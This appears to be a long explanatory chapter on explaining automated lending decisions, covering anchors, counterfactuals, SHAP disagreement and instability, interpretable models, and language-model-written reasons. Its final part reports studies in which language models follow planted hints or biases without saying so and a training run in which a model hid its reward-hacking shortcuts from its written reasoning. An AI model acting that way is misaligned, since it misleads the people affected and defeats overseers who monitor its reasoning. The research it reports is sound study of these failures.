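A reader of a LIME explanation cannot tell how far it extends to other cases. In a film review, "not" counts in favour of a positive rating when the next word is "bad", but a reader who has seen only that explanation might expect the same of "not good". To solve this problem, LIME's creators proposed a rule with explicit limits. An *anchor*, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define it, is a set of conditions that the case meets and that nearly always lead to the same output, whatever the other inputs are. Two numbers describe it:

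- *Precision* is the share of cases meeting the conditions for which the model gives the same output.
- *Coverage* is the share of all cases that meet the conditions.

The person running the method sets a minimum precision (95% in the original experiments), and the program looks for the rule with the widest coverage that reaches it. The program starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it tests the candidate rules on altered copies of the case, runs most of the tests on candidates that are hard to tell apart, and keeps the ten most precise. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the standard software for text data looks for the shortest rule instead, because coverage can take a lot of computation and short rules usually cover more.

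For the example applicant, one anchor is the rule that anyone with an income of at most €30,000 and debts of at least €8,000 is refused. Its precision is 100% because applicants who meet these conditions can score at most 59, even with the address bonus. The rule therefore shows that a longer stay at the address would not have prevented the refusal. It does not show how close the applicant came to approval or what would have been enough, and it does not cover someone with debts of €7,000.

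If the minimum is 95%, the program might choose a wider rule that starts at debts of €7,000. A few people who meet that rule would be approved, such as someone with an income of €30,000, debts of €7,000 and the address bonus, who scores 61. The wider rule is valid if such people make up no more than 5% of those it covers, but an applicant who reads it as certain would be wrong about them.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on data from Lending Club, an online lender. One anchor for a complex model was the rule that a credit score of 649 or below meant a bad loan. Across three types of model, the average anchor was right for 97% or more of the new loans it applied to, but it applied to only 17% to 29% of them. For models predicting whether released prisoners would be arrested again, the average anchor applied to between 1% and 7% of cases.

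Anchors have the lowest coverage in borderline cases, where almost any change to the inputs flips the output. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, including his age group, race, occupation and marital status, which together came close to a description of him. Borderline applicants may have the most reason to ask for an explanation, but Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be more useful for them.

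### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation starts from the outcome the applicant wanted. Wachter and colleagues compute it by turning the training procedure around. Instead of adjusting the weights to fit past cases, the search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data until the model gives the desired score. It minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ the altered data, f the model and y′ the desired score. The first term is large when the score for the altered data is far from y′, and the second is the distance between the altered and the real data. The program raises λ (lambda), the weight given to reaching the desired score, until the score is close enough. The search can reach different answers from different starting points, so Wachter and colleagues run it several times. They keep the best answer and suggest that the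 others could be offered as alternative explanations.

The example lender's rule is simple enough to do this by hand.

| Change | New score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by €6,000, to €36,000 | 60 | Approved |
| Debt down by €3,000, to €5,000 | 60 | Approved |
| Two years at the address | 59 | Refused |
| Two years at the address and debt down by €500 | 60 | Approved |

The nearest successful change depends on how the program measures distance. In euros, paying off €3,000 of debt is a smaller change than earning €6,000 more. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which measures how far a typical person's figure lies from the median. If this is €10,000 for income and €2,000 for debt, the income change has a distance of 0.6 and the debt change 1.5, so the lender would tell the applicant to earn more. The last row of the table adds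 a difficulty because somebody has to decide how many euros a year's wait is worth.

The answer also depends on how the program combines the changes. Adding up their sizes tends to give an answer in which only one or two inputs change, while adding up their squares spreads the change across more inputs. For example, if the address stays fixed and the program counts in euros, using squares would lead it to recommend earning €1,200 more and owing €2,400 less. That also reaches 60, but it is harder to explain and to act on.

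Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam results. For five students, they then computed what changes to these inputs would have produced an average prediction, and the results depended on the distance measure. With an unweighted squared distance, the program changed one student's earlier grade average from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4, neither of which is possible. With the median-based distance, it kept the earlier grades and changed the exam results. For the two Black students, it also changed their race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part, because it describes only some of the inputs the decision depends on.

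The counterfactual is the only one of the four outputs that gives the example applicant a target. It doesn't show how the rule treats everyone else, and an applicant who hears only about income will not know that paying off debt would also have worked. It also assumes that each input can change while the others stay the same. But someone who moves to another city for a better-paid job after two years at the same address gains points for income and loses five for the address. To account for this, the lender would need a causal model of how people's circumstances affect one another. Wachter and colleagues think that requiring lenders to build one and explain it to the public would be extremely demanding. They add that it is unnecessary when the applicant only wants to check the data for mistakes, since a wrong debt figure can be corrected without anything else changing.

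## What an explanation reveals about the model

LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals gave the example applicant four different explanations of one refusal, and all four were correct. People who receive such an explanation usually want to conclude more from it, such as that the first input listed matters most to the lender, or that improving it would raise the score. Whether these conclusions are true depends on the method, the baseline and how complicated the model is.

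### Two correct answers for one applicant

The earlier SHAP attributions used all applicants as the baseline. The lender could instead compare the applicant with those who scored 60 or slightly more. Their income averages €31,000, their debts average €5,000, and 40% of them have spent two years at their address, so their average score is 40 + 31 − 10 + 2 = 63.

| Input | Calculation | Attribution against narrow passes | Attribution against all applicants |
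|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 1 × (30 − 31) | −1 | −5 |
| Debt (thousands) | −2 × (8 − 5) | −6 | −4 |
| Two years at one address | 5 × (0 − 0.4) | −2 | −2.5 |
| **Total** | 54 − 63 | **−9** | **−11.5** |

Income falls from first reason to last, and debt now makes up two-thirds of the gap. The model and the applicant are the same as before. The order changed because people who narrowly pass earn about as much as this applicant but owe much less. Hwang and colleagues point out in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that a different baseline changes the quantity SHAP is estimating, so neither set of numbers is a better approximation. A refusal letter that gives income as the main reason is hard to interpret unless it also names the comparison group, and a lender that prefers one answer can choose the baseline that produces it.

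Both sets reflect the same rule, which deducts two points for every €1,000 owed. The applicant loses 4 points for owing €2,000 more than the average applicant, or 6 points for owing €3,000 more than people who narrowly pass. A reader who knows the baseline averages and that the score is a weighted sum can work out this weight, but an applicant who receives only a list of reasons knows neither.

### How often methods disagree

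For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded most when the methods picked different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. All but one thought the numbers were not comparable across methods, since LIME's are the coefficients of a formula and SHAP's are shares of a total.

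Krishna and colleagues then applied LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods to models trained on four datasets. One dataset covered 4,937 criminal defendants assessed by COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data with twenty inputs. It was stronger still for a model that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the top words. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked large patches almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient-based methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

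Little of this disagreement is due to chance, because the researchers used samples large enough to produce stable explanations. Some of it is also harmless. For the example lender, LIME's direct fit ranks debt above income because a thousand euros of debt changes the score more than a thousand euros of income, while SHAP with all applicants as the baseline ranks income above debt. Both describe the rule accurately. The figures therefore measure how often a reader who assumes all methods answer the same question would reach conflicting conclusions, not how often a method is wrong.

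Practitioners have no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to 25 researchers and engineers, who often justified their choice by the theory behind a method or how recent it was (33%), or by which explanation matched their intuition (32%). Intuition is a poor guide for finding faults in a model. A doctor who relied on it would have rejected a correct explanation that the pneumonia model treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreement between explanations in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve it, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

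*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, and using explanations alongside other checks on a model. More agreement would reduce some of the confusion among practitioners, but two methods can agree on a feature ranking that misleads the reader.

### One method, run several times

SHAP can also give different explanations of the same decision because it uses random sampling. Hwang and colleagues measured how much the explanations differ, using four datasets and five types of model. For each person, they kept the trained model fixed and computed the explanation five times, drawing 100 baseline cases each time, which gave ten pairs of explanations to compare. To judge whether a difference was large, they compared it with the differences between random variations on a shared ranking.

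The attributions barely changed in size from run to run, but their order often did. With one type of neural network, the three leading inputs differed by more than the reference level in 24% of pairs for census income data, 28% for German credit data, 30% for diabetes data and 49% for Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. Even the top input differed in 43% of pairs for Give Me Some Credit, but on the German credit and diabetes data the usual top input kept first place in about 96% of runs.

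When several inputs have nearly equal attributions, a tiny change is enough to swap their ranking. A refusal letter that lists the main reasons uses only the ranking, so the same applicant could get a different main reason if the lender ran the software again. High confidence in the prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation. On the smaller datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the baseline did.

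A larger baseline sample makes SHAP values more stable. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) used hospital records and found that increasing the sample from 100 cases to 1,000 cut the variance of SHAP values by a factor of between 5 and 21 for 14 patient measurements. But larger samples take longer, and Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions once with a sample of 100 cases. Replacing the sample with a few typical cases is faster and made the results much more stable. On Give Me Some Credit, however, the top three inputs then differed markedly from those for the full data in 78% to 90% of comparisons, so a stable explanation may consistently describe a different comparison from the one intended. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the spread.

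The tests mainly used 100 baseline cases, a common size in SHAP's own tutorials, and could not fully separate the effect of the choice of baseline cases from other randomness in the software. The percentages also depend on the chosen reference level. Still, anyone with access to a model can repeat the basic check.

### What attributions leave open

Suppose a lender names its baseline, computes SHAP exactly, and tells an applicant that income contributed −5 points compared with all applicants. The applicant can't infer from this whether earning more would help. It would help under the lender's rule, but the same attribution also fits a rule under which it would not.

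To see this, suppose half of the baseline group earns €25,000 and the other half €45,000, which keeps the average at €35,000. The table shows how many points each rule gives for income. Debt and address count as before.

| Income | Points under the lender's rule | Points under another rule |
|---|---|---|
| €25,000 | 25 | 35 |
| **€30,000 (the applicant)** | **30** | **30** |
| €35,000 | 35 | 25 |
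| €45,000 | 45 | 35 |
| Average for the baseline group | 35 | 35 |
| Income's attribution | −5 | −5 |

The applicant scores 54 under both rules, and the average score of 65.5 and all three attributions are also the same. Yet a €5,000 raise would lift the applicant's score to 59 under the lender's rule and cut it to 49 under the other. Nobody would write the second rule on purpose, but a trained model could have such a dip if borrowers in that income range happened to default more often in the records.

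Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, including SHAP and integrated gradients. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate parts, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own part.

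The theorem concerns a reader who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near the applicant, such as "more income helps" and "more income hurts". Call the reader's lowest chance of being right, across all models in which income helps, the specificity, and their lowest chance across all models in which it hurts the sensitivity. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

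A reader who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin has a half chance either way, so the sum is exactly 1. No way of reading the attribution can guarantee anything better. The same is true of deciding whether the model responds to an input at all. The proof works like the table. However the model behaves near the applicant, its behaviour further away can be changed until the baseline average produces any chosen attribution. This requires a sufficiently flexible type of model, as most neural networks are, and a baseline with some cases outside the applicant's neighbourhood.

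The theorem is about the worst case, and real models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. For data in tables, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better, probably because they describe how the model behaves near the case being explained. For images, no method did clearly better than chance.

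A SHAP value near zero does not show that a feature has no effect, since effects that cancel out can also produce a value of zero. One published study of clinical trials nevertheless concluded that eligibility criteria with SHAP values near zero had no effect on the trial's survival results.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. The lender could change the applicant's income to €31,000 and run the model again, which would give 55 under its own rule and 53 under the other. More general questions need more runs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a small change in any of ten inputs affects the output, catching over 90% of real effects with no false alarms, if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. A lender or regulator with access to the model could run these tests, but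 an applicant could not.

### Which models an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask a broader question: after someone has received a decision, does the explanation teach them anything more about how the model treats other cases? Their test has four steps:

1. Take all the models that the recipient considers possible. This set represents their background knowledge.
2. Keep only the models that give the applicant the score they received.
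3. Of those, keep only the models that would also produce the same explanation.
4. Draw other people at random and compare the predictions that the sets from steps 2 and 3 allow for them.

The explanation is *informative* if, with a probability above zero, the smaller set can no longer produce some combination of predictions that the larger one could. In symbols,

Pr( F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S ) > 0

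F_predict is the set from step 2, F_explain is the set from step 3, and S is the random sample. The bar followed by S means "the predictions for the people in S", and ⊊ means that the second collection contains everything in the first and more.

Suppose the example applicant knows that the score is a weighted sum. Many sets of weights would give a score of 54, but a gradient of 1 for income and −2 for debt means the weights on those inputs are 1 and −2. The explanation is informative because these weights restrict how the lender can treat other people. An applicant who knows only that the score is some smooth formula learns nothing about other people from the same gradient, because a smooth formula can have any slope at one point and any values elsewhere.

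Excluding at least one model is too weak a test of whether an explanation is informative. A decision tree, for example, is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a score. The score is constant between cut-off points, so its gradient is almost always zero. Reporting a zero gradient excludes only trees with a cut-off exactly at the applicant's figures, and the remaining trees can still give any group of other people every combination of scores that was possible before.

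Günther and colleagues proved the following results. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions that it asks about one case.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth formula, even with a limit on its slope | The slope is limited and can change only gradually |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one input each | The tree has a known maximum depth |
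| Anchor with a precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous formula | The tree has a known maximum depth |

The SHAP result holds because SHAP values for the applicant depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A tree with no depth limit can put each of the other people in a tiny box and give them any score without changing its outputs for the cases that affect the applicant's explanation. For every uninformative combination in the table, any finite number of explanations is still uninformative, though the proof for anchors assumes that the anchors do not overlap.

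Two kinds of explanation are informative for trees of any depth because each establishes the decision for a whole region of cases. If an anchor has a precision of exactly 100%, everyone who meets its conditions gets the same decision. If a counterfactual is the closest possible, no smaller change would alter the decision. In practice, however, programs find counterfactuals by a search that does not guarantee the closest one.

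The definition of "informative" in these results is weak, and an explanation that meets it may reveal little about the model. A decision tree of depth 20 can have about a million leaves, and the proof that SHAP is informative for such trees uses a sample of about a million people. An explanation can also be useful without meeting the definition. If a lender says it would have approved an applicant had their debts been €5,000, the applicant can't be certain what an arbitrary model would have decided at €4,900, but they may only want to know about €5,000.

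Günther and colleagues limit their claims in similar ways. Their theorems cover data in tables, and they leave text and language models for later work. They consider being informative necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be reliable. Uninformative explanations can still provide useful hints for exploring data or debugging, where a wrong guess does little harm and an engineer can check it. When people rely on an explanation for a high-stakes decision, Günther and colleagues advise adding information about how complex or stable the model is. For example, a bank could state the maximum depth of its trees along with the SHAP values.

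### Using a model that people can read

If explanations are reliable only for simple models, a lender could use a simple model from the start, and *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that it should. Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanations is that they cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the original model unnecessary. If a simple substitute agrees with the model for 90% of people, it misdescribes the model's decisions for the other 10%, and people can't tell from the explanation alone which group they are in.

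A substitute can also match a model's outputs but rely on different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to use age and history in a way that a linear formula cannot capture, so race may have mattered in the formula without being an input to COMPAS. She would call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" and reserve "explanation" for what a model computes.

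Rudin describes several kinds of interpretable model. A *rule list* is a short chain of conditions. One that predicts arrest within two years has three:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin adds that if clerks mistype 1% of those entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error.

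A *scoring system* adds and subtracts whole points, as the example lender and SCHUFA's new score do. One that predicts arrest within three years has five items. For example, an age of 18 to 24 at release adds a point, and an age of 40 or over subtracts one. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, and a total of 2 means 73.1%.

A computer can learn these models from past cases, but it has to balance accuracy against length. For rule lists, the program minimises

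share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best short model is computationally much harder than training an unrestricted one because the number of possible combinations is enormous. Rudin reports that specialised programs can solve moderately large problems in minutes, but many organisations lack staff with the necessary training.

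An *additive model* allows more flexibility. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = g₁(income) + g₂(debt) + g₃(years at address)

Debt might subtract no points up to €5,000 and then a growing number for each additional €1,000. Anyone can draw the three curves and read off the points. But a purely additive model cannot make the effect of debt depend on income.

SHAP gives the right attributions for additive models, and both rules in the income table above are additive. The applicant could not tell the rules apart because a SHAP value is only one number from a curve. If the lender published the curves, the dip at €35,000 would be obvious. The advantage of an interpretable model is therefore that people can inspect all of it, including how it treats applicants unlike themselves.

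### The cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She reports that for tabular data with meaningful inputs, interpretable and more complex models often don't differ significantly in performance. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to predict defaults with a black box and explain it afterwards. One team instead submitted an additive model, which won a prize. Interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the data. In Rudin's own work on failures in New York's electricity grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped more, because the team could see what was wrong with the data.

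In Krishna and colleagues' work on disagreement, logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum, was 84% accurate on the COMPAS data, the same as a neural network. On the German credit data it reached 74%, compared with 70% for the neural network and 75% for the best model, a large collection of decision trees. But the credit test covered only 200 people, and on the COMPAS data the models predicted the COMPAS tool's own risk rating, not actual arrests.

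All these comparisons date from 2022 or earlier, so they do not show how large the gap is for the latest models. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes post-hoc explanation, but it says that opaque models often achieve unprecedented performance by sacrificing interpretability. Even a small gap can matter to a large lender, since one percentage point is 10,000 decisions in a million.

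Rudin argues that accurate simple models should exist because, when data are limited, many different models fit them almost equally well, and a large and varied set of good models probably includes a simple one. She presents this as a theory about many fields and doesn't guarantee that it holds in each. Equally accurate models can also disagree about individual people, which is called *model multiplicity*, so a lender that switches to a readable model may refuse different applicants. Those applicants could see exactly how the new model reached their score, but not why the lender chose it over another model that would have approved them.

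Rudin suggests that governments ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are for the same task. This would at least replace general claims about accuracy with a figure for the specific decision. Rudin concedes that a ban could discourage companies from developing useful systems if governments applied it too widely.

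### In defence of post-hoc methods

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) rejects the idea that methods such as SHAP are wrong. It argues that a simple explanation of a complex model must leave things out, and that each method accurately describes the aspect it measures. The example supports this view, since both sets of attributions are true, but it would be a mistake to read either one as advice on what to change.

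Freiesleben and König conclude that people should choose a method for a stated purpose, and often use several. A counterfactual meant for recourse should leave out age, which nobody can reduce, while one meant for contestation should include it, because age discrimination is a reason to object. They severely criticize researchers in their own field for proposing methods with no clear purpose and judging explanations by whether they look intuitive. They also warn that most methods test models on unrealistic cases, where the models' outputs mean little.

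This defence also shows a gap in Rudin's main objection, which Afroogh and colleagues repeat. A substitute for a whole model cannot be both simpler than the model and identical to it, but an explanation does not have to replace the whole model. An anchor with a precision of 100% is completely faithful to the model in the cases it covers and does not apply to the rest. The objection applies to LIME's formula if a reader takes it for the model, but not to a limited statement that someone has checked.

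Defenders of explanation methods still have to address the theorems. A method can measure exactly what it is designed to measure without answering the reader's question, and a lender cannot fix this by providing more SHAP values. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging, but to build trust in a black box, they would rather have experts test its outputs against established knowledge and real results.

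Some systems may have no simple alternative. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, agrees with Rudin's criticism but argues that language models have made Rudin's solution unworkable in many fields, since a decision tree cannot do a language model's work. This argument applies more to a system that reads letters and medical reports than to a credit score based on a dozen numbers.

Leonelli proposes dividing the assessment of a benefits claim between two systems. A language model would read the documents and extract facts such as employment status, income and residency. A Bayesian network, a diagram of how facts affect one another's probabilities, would then do the reasoning. Experts would design the network in advance, and a claimant could challenge any link in it. The least certain step is extracting the facts. The network can send contradictory facts back to the language model,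 but if the model misreads someone's employment status in a way that fits the rest of the file, the network will reason correctly from a false premise.

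## Reasons written by language models

Few applicants could understand a table of SHAP values. A *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece, can turn one into a polite paragraph. Arunkumar V (2026) reports in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* that language models increasingly write the explanations people receive when a rule-based system turns down their request. These explanations read fluently whether or not they accurately reflect how the system reached its decision.

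A language model can produce written reasons for a loan decision in three ways. First, a model that makes the decision itself may write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Each new word depends on the words before it, so this text can affect the decision, but the model can also use parts of the application that it never mentions. Second, someone may ask the model for a justification after it has decided. This text cannot affect the decision, and the model composes it from the application and its own answer, as a loan officer might reconstruct her reasons from the file. Third, an ordinary credit model makes the decision, a program computes SHAP values or a counterfactual, and a language model only rewrites the result for a lay reader. Anyone who has the program's output can check the text against it.

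### Planting a hint

To find out whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers usually plant an influence and see whether the text mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses the hint that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, say, C.
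3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count the share of these cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint.

Researchers who check whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint must decide what counts as a mention. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), a second language model copies out every passage that refers to the hint, then sorts the reasoning into three groups: no mention, noticed but not used, and used. *Lie to Me* (2026) tried two scoring methods and got overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%, so small differences between studies mean little.

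Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that when a planted influence pushed models towards an answer, they rationalised the answer without acknowledging the influence. In 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises both studies and reports that the reasoning models mentioned relying on a hint in under 20% of cases. *Lie to Me* reports much higher rates, but for different models and with different scoring, so they are weak evidence that the problem has shrunk.

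A refused applicant would normally see only the model's final answer, which often leaves out a hint mentioned in the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which one of 12 openly available models gave the answer suggested by a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. This share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. *Lie to Me* reports, based on a rough keyword count, that GPT-OSS-120B, another of the 12 models, mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning and in none of its answers.

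In practice, the influences on a model are rarely as obvious as a professor's opinion. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 open models with preferences that were either stated or implied, and that came in the user's message or through a software tool. The reasoning mentioned acting on a preference less often when it was implied or came through a tool, and changing the instructions did not reliably remove the difference. Both conditions could occur in a bank's system, which may fetch credit reports through a tool and process names that can imply a person's ethnicity.

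### Loans and job applications

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran a similar test on decisions about people. They had seven language models decide on job interviews, loans and university places. Another language model read a few applications and proposed factors that might matter, such as gender or the formality of the writing. For each factor, the researchers compared decisions on two versions of the same application, one with the factor and one without it. They counted the factor as an "unverbalized bias" if it met two conditions:

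- Significantly more decisions flipped in one direction than in the other.
- The reasoning cited the factor in at most 30% of the flipped decisions.

"Bias" here means only a systematic shift, which may or may not be unfair.

One test used two versions of each of 2,500 synthetic loan applications, which differed by a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, which is about 90 extra approvals, and cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In its reasoning about one applicant, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other, though either explanation would look sensible to someone who read only that one.

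In the hiring test, all the gender effects that met both conditions favoured women and all the racial effects favoured Black applicants, by between 2.7 and 5.1 points. These shifts are small, and about a third of the effects across the three tasks had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. The seven models date from 2025. Some decisions may have flipped only because the wording changed. In those cases, leaving religion out of the reasoning would be accurate, so the 12.4% may understate how faithful the text was. But the test needs only inputs and outputs, so a regulator could run it on a system it cannot inspect.

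*Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures how strongly each concept in a question affects a model's answer and compares this with the concepts cited in the model's explanations. In its example, a model choosing between two job candidates gives reasons such as experience or problem-solving skills, which mask a gender bias. A deployer that knew this could stop using the model to compare men with women and keep it for other tasks.

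### Justifications requested afterwards

When a model writes that it rejected an option because some information was missing, a researcher can add that information and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with small open models on quiz questions, such as which film's director died later. Each possible answer came with a short profile, and the model had to name an option it had ruled out and say what that option's profile lacked. About 32% of the specific claims were false because the profile did contain the fact.

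For the other complaints, Rastogi added a sentence with the missing fact to the profile. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. When three models chose among four options, cases where only the missing fact changed the model's choice outnumbered cases where only the irrelevant sentence did by about 3.6 to 1. The effect did not appear in three other models, or in the original three when they had six options. A model's stated reason therefore sometimes affects its choice, but readers can't assume that it does.

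A lender could use the same check. If its language model writes that it refused an applicant because the file lacked proof of employment, the lender can add the proof and run the model again.

### Training a model to write better reasons

Providers can also train the reasoning itself, which may make it less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn a good grade without doing the task as intended. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

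Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that the run was small and did not contribute to any product, and that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A bank that trained its model to stop writing about applicants' ages might likewise end up with a model that still used age but gave other reasons.

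### Is incomplete reasoning still useful?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. It is not sufficient because a model can write coherent steps but reach its answer in another way.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replies that hint tests count an incomplete explanation as a wrong one. Any short text has to omit most of a model's calculation. For some of the small models tested, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When the models were allowed to write more, they mentioned the hint more often, in up to 90% of cases in some settings.

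Written reasoning can be useful evidence for engineers. At the end of Google's training run, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, and an engineer who read about one could investigate it. Arcuschin and colleagues also cite the argument that a model needs its written steps to solve sufficiently complex tasks, which makes the steps more informative. But a loan decision based on a dozen figures is probably not that complex.

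The defence does little to help a refused applicant. If religion decided the case and the letter discusses only debt, the applicant is not told the one fact that would have shown they had grounds to object. Omission can also be a legal problem. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that American rules on credit scoring forbid a lender to leave out any factor that was a principal reason for a refusal.

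### Rewriting SHAP values in plain language

A language model that only rewrites a technical explanation has an easier task. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two credit models on 24 inputs and ranked the inputs by their contribution to each of 500 predictions. They then asked three language models to restate these rankings as lists. Only one of the 3,000 lists contained an error, which changed a count of missed payments over two years to a count over two months.

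The researchers then withheld the rankings and provided only the applicant's data, the predicted risk and the outcome of the loan. On average, only 6% to 23% of the four main reasons the language models gave were among the real top four. Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would match about 17%. Giving the models two worked examples raised their scores to between 18% and 52%. A language model that explains another model's refusal without access to that model's attributions may therefore do little better than guessing.

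Copying a list of factors is easier than writing sentences about it. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) combined SHAP and LIME results, gave the four most influential factors to a small language model and asked for two or three sentences. In the case they describe, someone with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model put the risk of default at 94%, mostly because of the size of the loan. The language model's explanation left out the loan size and attributed the high risk to age, income and the venture. All three had lowered the risk, and age was not among the four factors supplied. The prompt had correctly stated whether each supplied factor raised or lowered the risk.

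Pratama and Tseng suspect that the language model's general expectations about borrowers overrode the numbers. They stress that one case is not a failure rate, and theirs came from a model with only 2.7 billion parameters. They propose three automatic checks for every text:

- Each factor it names was among those supplied.
- It gives the right direction for each factor.
- It names the largest factor.

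If a text fails a check, the lender sends a fixed template instead. These checks are easy to run and would have stopped the faulty text, but a text can pass all three and still mislead its reader. Suppose the imaginary lender wrote that it refused its applicant mainly because of a below-average income. The letter would match the SHAP values with all applicants as the baseline, but the lender would still have refused the applicant if their income had been average.

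### Reasons that people can act on

Catching this problem requires testing whether acting on the explanation would work. Arunkumar V did this for decisions that follow written rules, where a computer can work out the correct reasons exactly. In one case, a family applying for American public housing had assets over the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. A language model wrote that the assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. This was true, but a family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

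Arunkumar V calls an explanation *recourse-valid* if changing only the facts it cites, without changing what the person asked for, could turn the refusal into an approval. In symbols, this requires that

there is some y with D(y) = approve and yᵢ = xᵢ for every i outside C

Here x is the original application, y is an altered one, D is the decision rule and C is the set of cited facts that the person may change. If several rules each justify the refusal on their own, C must include at least one fact from each.

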